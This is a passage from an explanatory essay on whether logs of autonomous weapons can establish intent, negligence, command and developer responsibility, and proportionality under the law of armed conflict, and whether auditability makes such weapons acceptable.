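| Unforeseeable accident | The officer entered 0.85 and a hidden software fault changed it | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

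A log of the loaded value, the officer's name and the time would be the same in all five cases, so it fails the sufficiency test for the question "what did the officer intend?"

Other records can narrow the possibilities. A keystroke log would distinguish the accident from the other explanations. If the officer had lowered the threshold on twelve flights and dismissed a warning each time, a prosecutor could argue that the officer was reckless. Bo and colleagues add that lawyers' conclusions in a weapons review can end up in the weapon's manual. Using the weapon outside the permitted conditions could then help prove what the user knew or intended. But investigators would have to establish that the officer had read the manual. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems, can also keep users from noticing a risk.

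Bo and colleagues report two opposing views on whether autonomy makes intent easier or harder to trace. State representatives at a SIPRI workshop thought it made intent easier to trace, because users have to specify in advance what the weapon should attack. The opposite view, from the published literature, is that complex code makes it harder to trace harm to anyone's intent. The weapon's settings show what a user asked for, which is more than investigators often have after a rifle shot, but not why the user asked for it or whether the user understood what the classifier would do with the request.

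Negligence can still matter outside international criminal law. Some states criminalise certain negligent war crimes, and others treat carelessness as a disciplinary matter. A state can also be responsible for breaking the law of armed conflict even when no individual is guilty of a crime. States disagree, though, about whether carelessly striking civilians breaches the principle of distinction or a breach must be deliberate.

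Commanders face a lower standard in one respect, because they can be guilty if they failed to act when they should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes. Some scholars would call a commander negligent for not installing an available update that would have made a weapon more accurate, and a version log could prove that the update was not installed. But this form of responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate. A weapon cannot have criminal intent, so if no soldier committed a crime, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

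A log could prove that an operator who watched the ambulance strike and did not stop it had twenty seconds and a working stop button. International law is also unclear on whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing the crime. Failing to take precautions breaches the law of armed conflict but is not, by itself, a war crime.

Developers are harder still to hold responsible, even when traceability links identify them. Different teams may have written the code, labelled the images and set the parameters years before the war began. To convict a developer of assisting a war crime under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so carelessly labelling pictures of ambulances would not be enough.

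Bo and colleagues expect many breaches involving autonomous weapons to come from collective failures rather than one person's decision to commit a crime. They therefore want more use of administrative and safety investigations, which can examine procedures and equipment even when nobody suspects a war crime. A complete record is probably most useful in these investigations, because investigators can recommend a fix without proving anyone's state of mind.

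### Proportionality and hindsight

The proportionality rule compares the civilian harm attackers expected with the military advantage they anticipated. Both judgments come before the attack, while a log of the attack records what happened after them.

Suppose a commander believes there is a 5% chance that a bus carrying 20 people will pass the target. The expected harm is 0.05 × 20 = 1 death, though the law does not require commanders to calculate it this way. The actual result will be either 0 deaths or 20, so the attack will look either harmless or far worse than the commander's estimate, but the decision and its legality are the same either way.

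A military could store the commander's estimate before the attack and commit to it with a hash, which would stop anyone from inventing a better estimate later. A reviewer would still have to decide whether one expected death was a reasonable estimate given the information available, and whether that loss would be excessive. The law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against a rocket launcher, and the value of destroying the launcher may also depend on a wider plan that isn't in the weapon's data.

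Autonomy makes review harder because hours can pass between a weapon's activation and its strike. A commander might activate the weapon at 10:00, and it might strike at 14:02. If its camera recorded a bus near the target at 14:01, a reviewer can fairly ask why the governor did not stop the attack. The picture does not show what the commander expected at 10:00, so the reviewer also needs the traffic reports and intelligence the commander had then.

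Replay can make hindsight bias worse. If a newer version of the software recognises the ambulance, people may feel that somebody should have recognised it on the day. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down a judgment based only on the material available before the strike, and then looking at the result.

### Does auditability make these weapons acceptable?

Some governments argue for autonomous weapons on the grounds that their use can be audited. In a 2019 paper quoted by Bo and colleagues, the United States said such weapons could strengthen compliance with the law by making incidents easier to investigate and report. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the UN expert group that "accountability might even be improved" if automatic recordings gave investigators better evidence. The Vincennes case supports the general point that recordings help investigators, because the ship's tapes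 showed that confident memories were false. People who fire weapons by hand often leave no record except their own account.

Critics reply that better evidence helps little if only the state can read it. They are right that the American and British argument depends on access. A log that stays in a classified archive may improve the military's own training, but a victim's family cannot use it to learn what happened. Supporters can respond that classified evidence is still better than none, because witnesses forget and archives are sometimes opened later.

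A more basic criticism is that an audit comes after the harm. It cannot undo a strike on an ambulance, and opponents want rules that prevent the strike. Supporters can answer that studying near misses and blocked proposals may prevent the next such strike, which is why the Senate committee's repository would collect near misses. This answer is good for recurring faults but weaker when a military sends out thousands of identical weapons at once, because a fault could kill many people before anyone reads the first log.

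The critics' political worry is that auditing will make autonomous weapons look respectable. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. It warns that the 2023 directive's more detailed procedures may help speed up development. It accepts that some of the requirements could help keep people involved, but only if there are also prohibitions and the Pentagon is open about how it applies the requirements.

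Supporters of auditing can point out that recording rules are compatible with a ban, since Gubrud and Altmann designed their records to enforce one. States already use autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, so refusing to regulate their logs would leave those weapons in service with worse evidence of what they do. Opponents may still fear that governments will agree on logs to avoid agreeing on limits. Even a perfect record would not resolve the objection that a machine should never decide to kill someone. Auditability is a reason to prefer one autonomous weapon to another, but it cannot by itself justify having autonomous weapons.

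Critics also fear that audits will shift blame to the nearest operator. The record of every strike includes the operator's name, but the engineer who chose the training images and the official who approved the threshold may be named in other files or in none. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would go further and bar operators and commanders from citing the system's technical limits as an excuse. An operator without proper control of the targeting would have a duty to refuse to use the weapon. This would prevent people from blaming the machine, but a junior soldier with two weeks' training would find it very hard to refuse a direct order.

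Supporters reply that a fuller record should name whoever wrote the rules, approved the settings and accepted the test results, and show how long the operator had to decide and what was on the screen. Bo and colleagues similarly want states to set out in advance who is responsible for each decision, perhaps including developers. This would give the operator some protection, provided investigators follow the record back to the people who made the earlier decisions. The Tempe investigators did so when they looked beyond the distracted operator to Uber's safety culture.
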